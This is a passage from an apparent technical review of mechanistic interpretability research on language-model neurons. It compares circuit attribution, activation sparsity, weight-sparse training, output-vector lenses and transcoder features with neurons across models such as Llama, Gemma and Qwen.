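Another limitation of RelP is that it treats the normalisation and the attention weights as constants, so it doesn't count a neuron's effect on either. Entropy neurons act by changing the normalisation, and attention-deactivation neurons act by changing attention weights. A classification based on RelP circuits could therefore miss both families, however important they were.

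### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then looked at what the neurons in a circuit represent, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Here the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier traced these steps in a different model using learned features.

In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, 257 neurons each accounted for at least half a percent of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These 23 neurons fell into the same six groups as Anthropic's features: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying the name of a capital, and saying "Austin".

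They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Changing any group except the "state" group altered the model's top answer in ways that matched the group's description. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state.

They also tested one neuron from layer 23, described as responding to "is" in sentences about state capitals, on all 50 questions. Scaling its activation between zero and twice its normal value switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most questions. This is more convincing than the group tests because it covers many questions and doesn't push the neuron far outside its usual range. It also shows that changing a single neuron can change the answer, which Huang and colleagues never saw when they replaced neurons one at a time in GPT-2 XL.

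However, the 23 neurons are only 9 percent of the 257, and Arora and colleagues chose them partly because the neurons' descriptions made sense. They had already removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. The example shows that some neurons in the circuit correspond to steps of the reasoning, but the other 234 might do anything from supporting those steps to keeping the answer grammatical. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

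### Same task, different neurons

A circuit that works for one question may not be the circuit for the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples $i$, they took the tenth of the neurons with the highest attribution, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, consisted of the neurons that appeared in at least half of these sets. They measured consistency by the average share of each example's neurons that belong to the task's circuit:

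$$\text{reuse}=\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

The median was 3.9 percent with integrated gradients and 4.5 percent with RelP. When Li and Subramani used whole attention heads and MLP blocks instead of neurons, it was 88.6 and 78.4 percent. Although 4 percent is low, it is more than chance would produce, because almost no neuron would appear in half of the sets if they were random tenths of the model.

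The neurons that did recur were specific to their task. With integrated gradients, removing a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's neurons did. With RelP, the difference was 26.8 points. Heads and blocks recurred more but were less specific to a task. For them, the difference was only 0.7 points with integrated gradients and 5.4 with RelP, because circuits for unrelated tasks shared many of them.

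The low reuse could mean that the model scatters a task over its neurons haphazardly, or that different examples need different facts. A question about Dallas needs Texas neurons that a question about Oakland doesn't, even if both use the same neuron for naming capitals. Li and Subramani found a similar case with learned features in Gemma 2 2B. In sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something, removing the 256 features shared by at least half of the examples didn't reduce accuracy. Removing each example's own top features made the right name far less likely. Apparently the shared features represent the sentence template, and the features that pick the name vary from example to example.

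Arora and colleagues' grammar tasks avoid this problem because every example within a task depends on the same distinction. This may be why a single set of 200 neurons worked on sentences that weren't used to choose it.

The choice of attribution method is a more serious problem. For the same task in the same model, the neuron circuits from integrated gradients and RelP had an average overlap of 0.16, measured as the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 neurons with that overlap share about 28. Addition had the highest overlaps, at 0.32 to 0.43, but even there, anyone who labels a neuron "part of the addition circuit" needs to check the label with more than one method.

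Learned features had much the same strengths and weaknesses in Gemma 2 2B, the only model where Li and Subramani tested them:

| Measure | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse across examples | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Extra damage to the circuit's own task, relative to baseline accuracy | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Average size of a task's circuit | 2,242 | 226 |

Most of the difference in reuse comes from addition, where reuse was 4 percent for neurons and 41 percent for features. Much of the tenfold difference in size follows from how Li and Subramani chose the units. They took the top tenth of all 239,616 neurons, but the top tenth of only those features that changed when they altered the prompt, of which there were between about 10,700 and 31,100. Their SAEs also read the residual stream, where a single feature can carry the output of attention heads and many earlier neurons. Still, it took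 far fewer features than neurons to do a similar amount of damage, so features may well give the more compact description of these tasks.

### Ordinary text

Grammar templates and quiz questions are easy to study but make up very little of the text a model processes. Tigges and colleagues ran a pruning test on ordinary predictions in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each token, the model's router chooses experts with a total of 4,096 neurons per layer. Keeping only the 320 strongest activations in each layer, or 7.8 percent, raised the loss by 2.9 percent.

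If the loss is normally 2 nats per token, this rise is 0.058 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 6 percent on a typical prediction. The same average could come from a few large failures. If the loss rises by 2.9 nats on one token in 50 and stays the same on the others, the average rise is again 0.058 nats, but the model is about 18 times less likely to predict that one token correctly. The choice of test text therefore matters, and testingthewaters asked what text the result is based on.

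inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense. For each model, the study measured how many neurons had to stay on per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 percent. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number of neurons rose in every family:

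| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The number of neurons needed rises with model size even though the share falls, because larger models have many more neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many as the smallest, and the share it needs is a little over half as large, so the number it needs is about twenty times as large. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) also found that, in several model families, larger models can do without a larger share of their MLP activity.

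The figure of 286,000 is far larger than the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed, but the two tests have very different requirements. Choosing between "is" and "are" requires only one distinction, while keeping the loss nearly unchanged requires preserving all the information the model has about the next token. The methods also select neurons differently. Attribution estimates a neuron's effect on the answer, while pruning by strength keeps a neuron that fires strongly even if it has no effect on this prediction. A better selection method might need far fewer than 286,000 neurons.

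The share of neurons kept matters more than the number for deciding whether neurons can be classified. If a model keeps 21.5 percent of its neurons on the average token, the average neuron is kept on 21.5 percent of tokens. A neuron that responds only to the Titanic should be needed on far fewer. So either many neurons do something much broader, or the pruning rule keeps many activations that a given token doesn't need. The second is probably at least part of the explanation, since the rule sets the same quota for easy and hard tokens.

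The number of neurons matters more for explaining a single prediction. Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to find out why a model predicted one word, even if every description is perfect. Families would be especially useful here if they could reduce the list to a few hundred functions.

It isn't clear how far the 7.8 percent from Tigges and colleagues applies to other models. They left the shared expert, the neurons that process every token, untouched and didn't count it. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Tigges and colleagues' rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12 percent for the same rise in loss. That is still below the 21.5 percent for the largest Gemma 3, but much closer to it than 7.8 percent is.

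Routing can also make neurons look more selective than they are, as inneratom-ai found in two mixture-of-experts models other than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An expert that receives mostly punctuation will contain neurons that fire on few distinct tokens, whatever they compute. When K-means rather than the router sorted the tokens into groups, the neurons looked almost as selective.

Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used sparse probes and found that expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models. The difference was larger in models that send each token to a smaller fraction of their experts. Clean neurons in a mixture-of-experts model are therefore weak evidence about dense models, whether they only look clean because the router sorts the tokens or training with a router actually makes them cleaner.

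Some broad abilities depend on an identifiable minority of neurons. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, a 2026 study of six such models, ranked the routed neurons in each layer by their importance for a type of task. Zeroing the top tenth for code cut scores on two programming benchmarks to 0.4 percent or less. Removing the same number of low-ranked neurons left scores within five points of the original. A tenth of a model's routed neurons is still a large set, and the result doesn't show whether those neurons handle code specifically or something more general that code requires.

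### Training with fewer connections

Researchers can train a model in a way that encourages clean neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small models of Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, so spreading a concept over many neurons has little benefit.

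Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else in the model fixed at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing the circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks.

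The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects that a string has opened. Another produces a positive signal for a double quotation mark and a negative signal for a single one. Later in the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark.

For a second circuit, which counts how deeply a list is nested, the researchers used their understanding to predict mistakes. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did indeed start closing long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. Few other studies of circuits have tested an explanation this directly. (The simplified account of this circuit leaves out 48 MLP neurons, so even here the description isn't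 complete.)

The factor of 16 probably overstates how tangled ordinary models are. Gao and colleagues measure a circuit's size by counting its connections, the nonzero weights between its parts. In a dense model nearly every weight is nonzero, so ten neurons that each read from 50 channels have 500 connections, even if only a few of those connections matter. A dense circuit could therefore have the same number of neurons as a sparse one and still count as many times larger.

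Sparse training also didn't give every neuron a single meaning. Only some parts of the quotation-mark circuit had one meaning across the whole training distribution. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that sharing a few units between concepts may be useful to a model in itself. If so, removing most of the connections would reduce the number of polysemantic neurons but not eliminate them.

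These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so they are unlikely to replace them. Gao and colleagues have begun training sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This suggests that the two models represent the type of mark in related ways, but the translated change needn't correspond to any individual neuron in the dense model.

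### Sparse neurons without a meaning

A network could be sparse even if none of its neurons had a clear function. Suppose it has 1,000 neurons and each responds to a random 1 percent of words. The prediction after any word then depends on about ten neurons, and those ten could be faithful and complete. But the only accurate description of a neuron would be the list of words that activate it. Pruning can't distinguish such a network from one in which every neuron has a clear function, so Tigges and colleagues needed their separate work on modes and descriptions to rule this out.

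A neuron can also have an obvious meaning without being sparse. One that tracks how formal a text is would contribute at every token, so it would be counted in a pruning test among the neurons needed each time. The facts that Shone and Dunlap traced also depend on many neurons, but those neurons are still readable.

Sparsity determines how much of a neuron's activity a label has to cover. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, strong activations have most of the influence and were easier to describe precisely, so a label that fits only those could be enough. The dense models that inneratom-ai tested need a much larger share of their activations to stay within the same loss budget. In the largest Gemma 3, a label would probably also have to fit many weaker activations, which made neurons look polysemantic in earlier studies.

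## Whether to classify a neuron by what activates it or by what it writes

A neuron that looks polysemantic from the texts that activate it can still have one clear effect. GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL covered only what activates them, as did the search for neurons that respond to French. In GPT-2, token detectors and position neurons are grouped by what activates them, while prediction and suppression neurons are grouped by what they write. A neuron can therefore belong to a clear family by one of these criteria and to none by the other.

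Almost any text can be an input, but a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector. Because each pole can only vary how much of one direction it adds, its output would look simpler than its triggers even in a badly tangled network. That simplicity is informative only if the direction has a single meaning.

### The neuron that adds "John"

The neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" for both John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel is in layer 28, near the end of the network. Shone and Dunlap point out that an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. Someone sorting neurons by such descriptions probably wouldn't group this one with others that promote names.

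Its output is also easy to misread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its output vector lowers the score of "John" by 0.4 per unit of activation and barely affects other tokens. It would then count as a suppression neuron by the statistics that Gurnee and colleagues used for GPT-2. But this neuron's activation is negative whenever its gate is open. With a gate value of 2 and an up value of −3, the activation is about −5.3, which raises the score of "John" by about 2.1, so the neuron acts as a prediction neuron in use.

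The neuron's positive activations occur only when the gate is nearly closed. With the same up value of −3 and SiLU at its minimum of −0.28, the activation is 0.84, which would lower the score of "John" by about 0.3. Counting the positive pole as a separate unit would therefore add one that probably does very little.

Gerstner and Schütze note that reversing both the up vector and the output vector leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. Two neurons that do the same thing could therefore have opposite output vectors, so classifying neurons by output also requires knowing the activation's sign when the neuron is strongly active.

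### Reading an output vector through later layers

Multiplying an output vector by the unembedding matrix shows only the vector's direct effect on the next token. This works reasonably well for a neuron in layer 28, but a neuron in layer 5 may act mostly through the layers above it. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

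The J in the name stands for Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. In this case it holds the change in each coordinate of the final residual stream per small change in each coordinate at layer $\ell$. Averaging it over many positions in many texts gives one matrix per layer, and the reading of an output vector $w$ is

$$W_U\,J_\ell\,w,\qquad J_\ell=\mathrm{average}\left(\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right)$$

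where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Suppose a vector has no direct effect on "Austin", but each unit of it raises a later neuron's activation by 0.5, and each unit of that activation raises the score of "Austin" by 2. The direct method gives 0 for "Austin", and the J-lens gives 1.

The averaging is also a weakness. If the later neuron is available in only a quarter of contexts, the reading falls to 0.25, and effects with opposite signs in different contexts can cancel completely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average. Their improved version fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster of activations and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings.

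Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to re-examine three reasons researchers have given for abandoning neurons. They tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or adding the neurons' outputs at other layers.

One reason to doubt that neurons are the right unit was that they fire on unrelated inputs. This can happen in at least three ways. A neuron may add something useful in both contexts, as the "John" neuron does. It may respond to one kind of input with its positive pole and another with its negative pole. Or its output vector may contain two unrelated concepts, so that it adds both every time and the rest of the model has to cancel or ignore one. Only the third way creates the interference that is the drawback of superposition. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled.

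This is better evidence against neurons being jumbles of features than a coherent set of top examples would be, because it concerns what the rest of the model receives. But the other 99 percent of cases don't necessarily involve exactly one concept. A vector would not count as containing two concepts if it had no readable concept, or if it had one readable concept and another that no word describes. For example, the neurons that Feucht and colleagues found for addition write parts of an angle, and entropy neurons change how confident the model is. A lens that produces words is likely to miss both functions.

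Another reason was that representations seem to change from layer to layer. If every layer represented information differently, researchers could compare output vectors only within a layer and would have to rebuild each output family dozens of times. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so it is reasonable to group a neuron in layer 12 with one in layer 20 if their output vectors are similar. The finding also fits the architecture, since each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it.

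The third reason was that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree, but consider the facts readable anyway, because most of the neurons involved represent related concepts. If so, a classification of neurons shouldn't have a class for each fact, since the same neurons for a country or for capital cities could contribute to many facts. "Related" is a loose standard, though, and it would help to know how often a judge would also find related concepts in other neurons that are active on the same prompt.

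The two sides of a neuron also have different uses. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that depends on context. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by looking at both sides, then used the activations to detect harmful text and the output vectors to steer the model. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but they steered about as well as trained methods. This is what one would expect if outputs are cleaner than inputs, though detection and steering are such different tasks that the comparison is only suggestive.

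### Splitting one neuron into several components

There is also evidence that a single output vector can hold several meanings. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, developed a method called ROTATE that splits a neuron's weight vectors into parts without running the model on any text. It relies on kurtosis, the statistic that picked out prediction and suppression neurons. Starting from a weight vector $w$, ROTATE searches for a rotated version $v$ that minimises

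$$-\lambda\log\bigl(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\bigr)+1-\cos(v,w)$$

where $U$ is the unembedding matrix and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. The first term rewards directions that single out a few tokens. The rest of the expression penalises directions that point away from $w$. After finding one direction, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel, ROTATE hides the tokens that stood out and searches again. It does this 50 times for each weight vector.

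Avrahamy and colleagues applied this method to 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two of Gemma-2-2B-it. On the input side, they took the texts that most activated each neuron and assigned each text to the channel it matched best. Removing a channel from the gate vector reduced the neuron's activation on the texts assigned to it almost to zero, while removing a different channel left the activation nearly unchanged. Some of this contrast follows from the way they matched texts to channels, but the result still suggests that one gate can have several separable triggers.

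The channels don't account for everything that activates a neuron. For each text that strongly activated a neuron, a language model had to pick the matching channel's description from five options, four of them from other neurons. It was right 49 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. If it guessed whenever it found no match, it identified the right channel without guessing for only 36 to 50 percent of the texts. Features from sparse autoencoders did worse, at 36 to 49 percent before correcting for guessing.

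To test the output side, the researchers put a neuron's output vector into a prompt that made the model turn it into words. When they removed one channel from the vector, that channel's words became 87 to 90 percent less frequent. Removing a different channel made those words slightly more frequent on average. Several groups of words can therefore contribute separately to one output vector.

Different texts can activate different input channels of a neuron, but all of its output channels contribute whenever it fires. If the output channels are unrelated, the neuron adds unrelated concepts together. Shone and Dunlap found that this is rare.

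Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it suggests how both results could be right. Its activation is 2.76 on a comparison in C code and −4.53 on a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817". When positive, it promotes dashes, brackets that close a line of code, and words such as "negative" and "positive". When negative, it promotes "wasn't" and "didn't", words for "until" in several languages, and "wait". This is a strange mixture for one neuron, but the negative pole is easy to understand because all three groups of words help to say that something happened late. The positive pole is harder to summarise, since closing brackets have little to do with negation except that both are common in code.

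So the number of channels isn't the number of functions. A fair comparison with the 1 percent figure would require mixing pairs of output channels from the same pole with pairs from different neurons, then asking a judge who doesn't know their origin which pairs are related. If the judge called same-pole pairs related no more often than the others, ROTATE would be strong evidence against the idea that an output vector has one meaning.

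It's also uncertain whether the model uses these components, because any vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways. ROTATE finds much the same channels from different random starts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9, so the results don't depend much on where the search begins. But a search can reliably find directions that no part of the model uses separately.

Avrahamy and colleagues also checked whether the channels merely reorder the tokens that already rank highest for a neuron's gate vector. For 20 neurons in Gemma, 97 percent of the channels' top tokens were outside the vector's own top 200, and their median rank was about 122,000 out of 256,000. They take this as a sign that ROTATE uncovers hidden content. It could also mean that many of these tokens have little to do with the vector, since random tokens would have a median rank of 128,000. The median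 doesn't show which explanation is right, because tokens strongly opposed to the vector would rank near the bottom and could also move it towards the middle.

The channels do help describe neurons. For each of 150 random neurons in Llama, the researchers combined the input channels into one description for its positive activations and one for its negative activations. They compared these ROTATE descriptions with ones from the same source as the description that failed to mention "John". On moderately strong activations, where descriptions based on the strongest examples tend to fail, a judge preferred the ROTATE descriptions in 63 to 69 percent of comparisons.

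### Classes that relate input to output

Gerstner and Schütze classify gated neurons by comparing the output vector with the two vectors on the input side. If the output vector points the same way as the up vector $u$, the neuron adds

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)\,u$$

to the residual stream, up to a positive factor, where $g$ is the gate vector. With the gate open, this strengthens whatever component along $u$ was already there, whether positive or negative. If the output vector points the opposite way, the sum gets a minus sign and the neuron weakens that component. Counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 or below −0.5 as a match gives six classes:

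| Class | Output and up vectors | Output and gate vectors | Example in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Aligned or opposed | Promotes "review" where it is already likely |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Unrelated | Promotes "well" after "Oh" |
| Depletion | Opposed | Aligned or opposed | Usually pushes against "again" |
| Conditional depletion | Opposed | Unrelated | Promotes "these" where "today" is likely |
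| Proportional change | Unrelated | Aligned or opposed | Promotes "when" in proportion to signs of a time expression |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Promotes "there" after "here or" |

Understanding the "these" neuron requires looking at both what activates it and what it writes. Its input vectors detect when "these" is absent from the model's current prediction and words like "today" or "nowadays" are present. The neuron then promotes "these", probably because "these days" would fit. Its inputs alone would suggest a neuron about the present, and its output alone would suggest one about grammar. It counts as a depletion neuron because it promotes the word whose absence it detects.

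In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons fall into the first five classes, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. More than 80 percent of these are conditional enrichment neurons. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that such neurons add related information to a concept, such as "Dublin" after the model has read "Ireland". They had not yet tested this with ablations.

The cutoff of 0.5 makes the last class look less orderly than it is. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. A neuron with a similarity of 0.3 would count as unrelated, although its vectors match about 19 times better than that. Gerstner and Schütze found no cluster of neurons around zero in the models they studied, and many neurons in this class seem to strengthen or weaken their input to some extent. (Real weights aren't spread evenly in all directions,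 so the chance level is probably higher than 0.016.)

Perpendicular gate and up vectors can also check for the same concept. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the gate vector is $(1,0)$, the up vector is $(0,1)$ and the direction for "well" is $(1,1)$. Both vectors then have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "well". Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. A neuron that used $(1,0)$ for both vectors would be strongly active across half of the plane. The neuron with perpendicular vectors has strong positive activations in only a quarter of it, so it detects "well" more precisely. A neuron in a "conditional" class may therefore not depend on any separate condition.

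All six examples come from the last layers, and Gerstner and Schütze chose them from neurons that clearly promote or suppress certain tokens. They acknowledge that their interpretations may not apply to polysemantic neurons or earlier layers.

### Whether adding "John" is one function or two

The "John" neuron sends later layers the same vector whether the prompt is about passwords or the Bible, so for someone tracing how the model arrives at "John", it has one function. Someone who wants to detect questions about password cracking has to treat it as having two, because its activation alone can't distinguish those questions from ones about the Bible. So does someone who wants to remove the model's knowledge of the cracking tool, because switching the neuron off would also weaken the model's answer about the Gospel.

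The inputs differ in topic, but the neuron might respond whenever earlier layers have produced evidence that the answer is "John". We could test this by asking the model who wrote *Paradise Lost*, which should activate the neuron because the answer is John Milton, and who wrote the third Gospel, which should not because the answer is Luke. If the neuron passed many tests of this kind, "the answer is probably John" would describe its input, and it would have one function whether we classified it by its input or its output. If it fired on questions about the Gospels regardless of the answer, and not on the Milton question, it would be two detectors that share an output.

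Tigges and colleagues already use both sides when they group a neuron's firings by what caused them and what used the result. Their modes describe the jobs of individual neurons, however, and a classification also has to group different neurons together. It could do this by recording three things for each pole: what activates it, what it adds, and how the two are related. The neurons above would then have entries like these:

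| Pole | Active when | Adds | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John" neuron, negative | The text concerns John the Ripper or the fourth Gospel | "John" | Several topics, one answer |
| Neuron 9005, positive | Code or formal text involves signs or negation | "negative", "positive", dashes, closing brackets | Continues the same kind of text |
| Neuron 9005, negative | Something happens after a delay | "wasn't", "until", "wait" | Expresses the same idea |
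| "these" neuron, active pole | "today" is likely and "these" is not | "these" | Offers another phrase |

The first two columns after the pole's name could hold almost anything, so sorting by every combination would produce far too many classes. Just 50 kinds of input and 50 kinds of output would make 2,500 classes, most of them probably empty. The relation is a better basis for broad families, and each neuron's own entry can give the particular words.

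Such a family would be most useful if knowing what activates a neuron helped to predict what it writes, or the reverse, as it does for suppression neurons in GPT-2 and most token detectors in OPT. "Promotes a name" doesn't meet this standard yet, because knowing that a neuron adds "John" gives little idea of which texts activate it.

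## Whether learned features find anything that neurons lack

Transcoder features, like neurons, read from the residual stream and write to it along fixed directions, so researchers can compare their weights directly. If most of a transcoder's features match neurons in the layer, classifying the features largely means classifying the neurons again. Otherwise, the features that don't match a neuron might be parts of the model that neuron families miss.

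The original case for transcoders took it for granted that neurons were unsuitable. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, considered neurons too polysemantic for tracing circuits. SAE features were easier to read, but each usually combined so many neurons that following one through an MLP meant keeping track of every neuron's nonlinearity. With a transcoder in each layer, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer is simply

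$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

where $z_i$ is the earlier feature's activation, $d_i$ is the direction it writes and $e_j$ is the direction the later feature reads. Only $z_i$ depends on the text, so the dot product describes the connection in general. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 and 38 of them.

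This comparison left out the layer's own neurons. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues added them in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

### Neurons without their weak activations

Learned features are mostly off, while neurons are usually slightly active. To make neurons sparse too, Ye and colleagues kept the ten largest activations in a layer at each token and set the rest to zero. They then ran standard SAE tests on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The tests included automatic descriptions, scored by how well they predict activations, and sparse probes for properties such as sentiment.

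| Units | Description score | Accuracy at detecting properties |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| SAE features | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Neurons, ten largest activations | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Neurons, all activations | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Dropping the weak activations makes neurons almost as easy to describe as learned features, but worse than random neurons at detecting properties. So the weak activations are hard to describe but contain information that a classifier can use.

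One of the researchers also rated 50 units of each kind by reading the ten texts that activated each unit most strongly. The researcher found a recognisable pattern in 27 of the transcoder features, 18 of the thresholded neurons, 15 of the SAE features and 14 of the ordinary neurons. Much of the transcoder's lead came from features that respond to a particular word or punctuation mark. In each of the four groups, 8 to 11 units tracked a broader concept. The title's "nearly as interpretable" fits the comparison with SAEs better than the one with transcoders. The researcher found no pattern in most of the neurons, which is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's 90 percent, although one person reading ten texts could easily miss a neuron's function.

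The two methods can score similarly and still find different things. Ye and colleagues compared the direction each transcoder feature writes with the neurons' output vectors. Only 3.2 percent of the 16,384 features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a neuron, and 66 percent had no neuron above 0.3. Fourteen of 50 unmatched features tracked a concept, compared with 8 of 50 unmatched neurons. Ye and colleagues couldn't tell whether the transcoder had split neurons into simpler parts or invented features that the layer doesn't have.

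The search probably also missed some matches. It matched by highest cosine similarity, so it would miss a feature that copied a neuron's negative pole, which writes the reverse of the neuron's output vector.

### Matching features to neuron poles

Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski, of Anthropic and its fellowship programme, did count both poles in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They studied 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and trained more of their own.

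A transcoder feature has one input direction, but a gated neuron has two, so Shabalin and Piotrowski first had to find a single direction for each pole. If the gate value $g$ is large, SiLU leaves it nearly unchanged, so the activation is close to $gu$, where $u$ is the up value. This product equals a quarter of the difference between $(g+u)^2$ and $(g-u)^2$. The first square is large when the input lies along the sum of the gate and up vectors, and the second is large when the input lies along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore use up plus gate as the input direction of the positive pole, and up minus gate as that of the negative pole (its sign is a convention). They keep only the strongest poles in a layer at each token, usually 32 to 128.

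The approximation works best when the gate and up values are similar in size, but it still works when they differ by a fair amount. With a gate value of 6 and an up value of 2, the direction that raises the activation fastest is 2 times the gate vector plus 6 times the up vector. If the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, this direction still has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with their sum.

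A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its input and output directions both match those of the same neuron, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the analysis. Such matches can't be accidents, because the best match for a random direction in Gemma 3 4B would have a similarity of only about 0.09, given 2,560 residual stream dimensions and 20,480 poles per layer. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features also form a separate cluster. But the similarity that best separates this cluster from the other features varies between 0.6 and 0.9, so the number of neuron features depends on the cutoff.

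Neuron features also tend to fire when their neurons do. If we pick one token where a typical neuron feature fires and one where it doesn't, the neuron is more active on the first about 98 percent of the time. But the features fire only about a third as often as their neurons, so they cover just part of what activates the neurons.

### How much of a transcoder copies neurons

Neuron features are usually a small part of the dictionary but fire more than ten times as often as other features. These are the shares about two-thirds of the way through several models, with a cutoff of 0.6:

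| Model | Features in the layer's dictionary | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 164,000 | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32,000 | 13.0% | 38.0% |

Neuron features make up a larger share of the dictionary in larger Gemma models partly because those models have more neurons to copy. But the 27B model has about 43,000 poles per layer and 97,000 neuron features, so its transcoder must also have learned several versions of many poles.

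The main result, that neuron features account for over half of the activations in late layers, depends on the cutoff and the layers chosen. With a cutoff of 0.7, the average share over the second half of each model ranges from 14 to 59 percent and exceeds 50 percent for seven of the 13 transcoders. In the first half, it ranges from 10 to 46 percent, and in the earliest layers of Gemma 3 4B it is close to zero.

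How often a feature fires doesn't determine how much it matters, so Shabalin and Piotrowski also counted neuron features in attribution graphs. For every transcoder they tested this way, neuron features made up at least 38 percent of the features in the last third of the layers and at most 33 percent in the first third. Classifying neurons would thus cover a good part of what transcoders find late in a model but much less of what they find early. This fits the older probing result of Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, who thought early layers rely more on superposition.

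### Which features recur across seeds

Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds disagree about many of their features. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the same kind of test on transcoders, using layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. A feature recurs if the other transcoder has one with input and output similarities above 0.7. The transcoders in this table are of the TopK type:

| Features in dictionary | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both |
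|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

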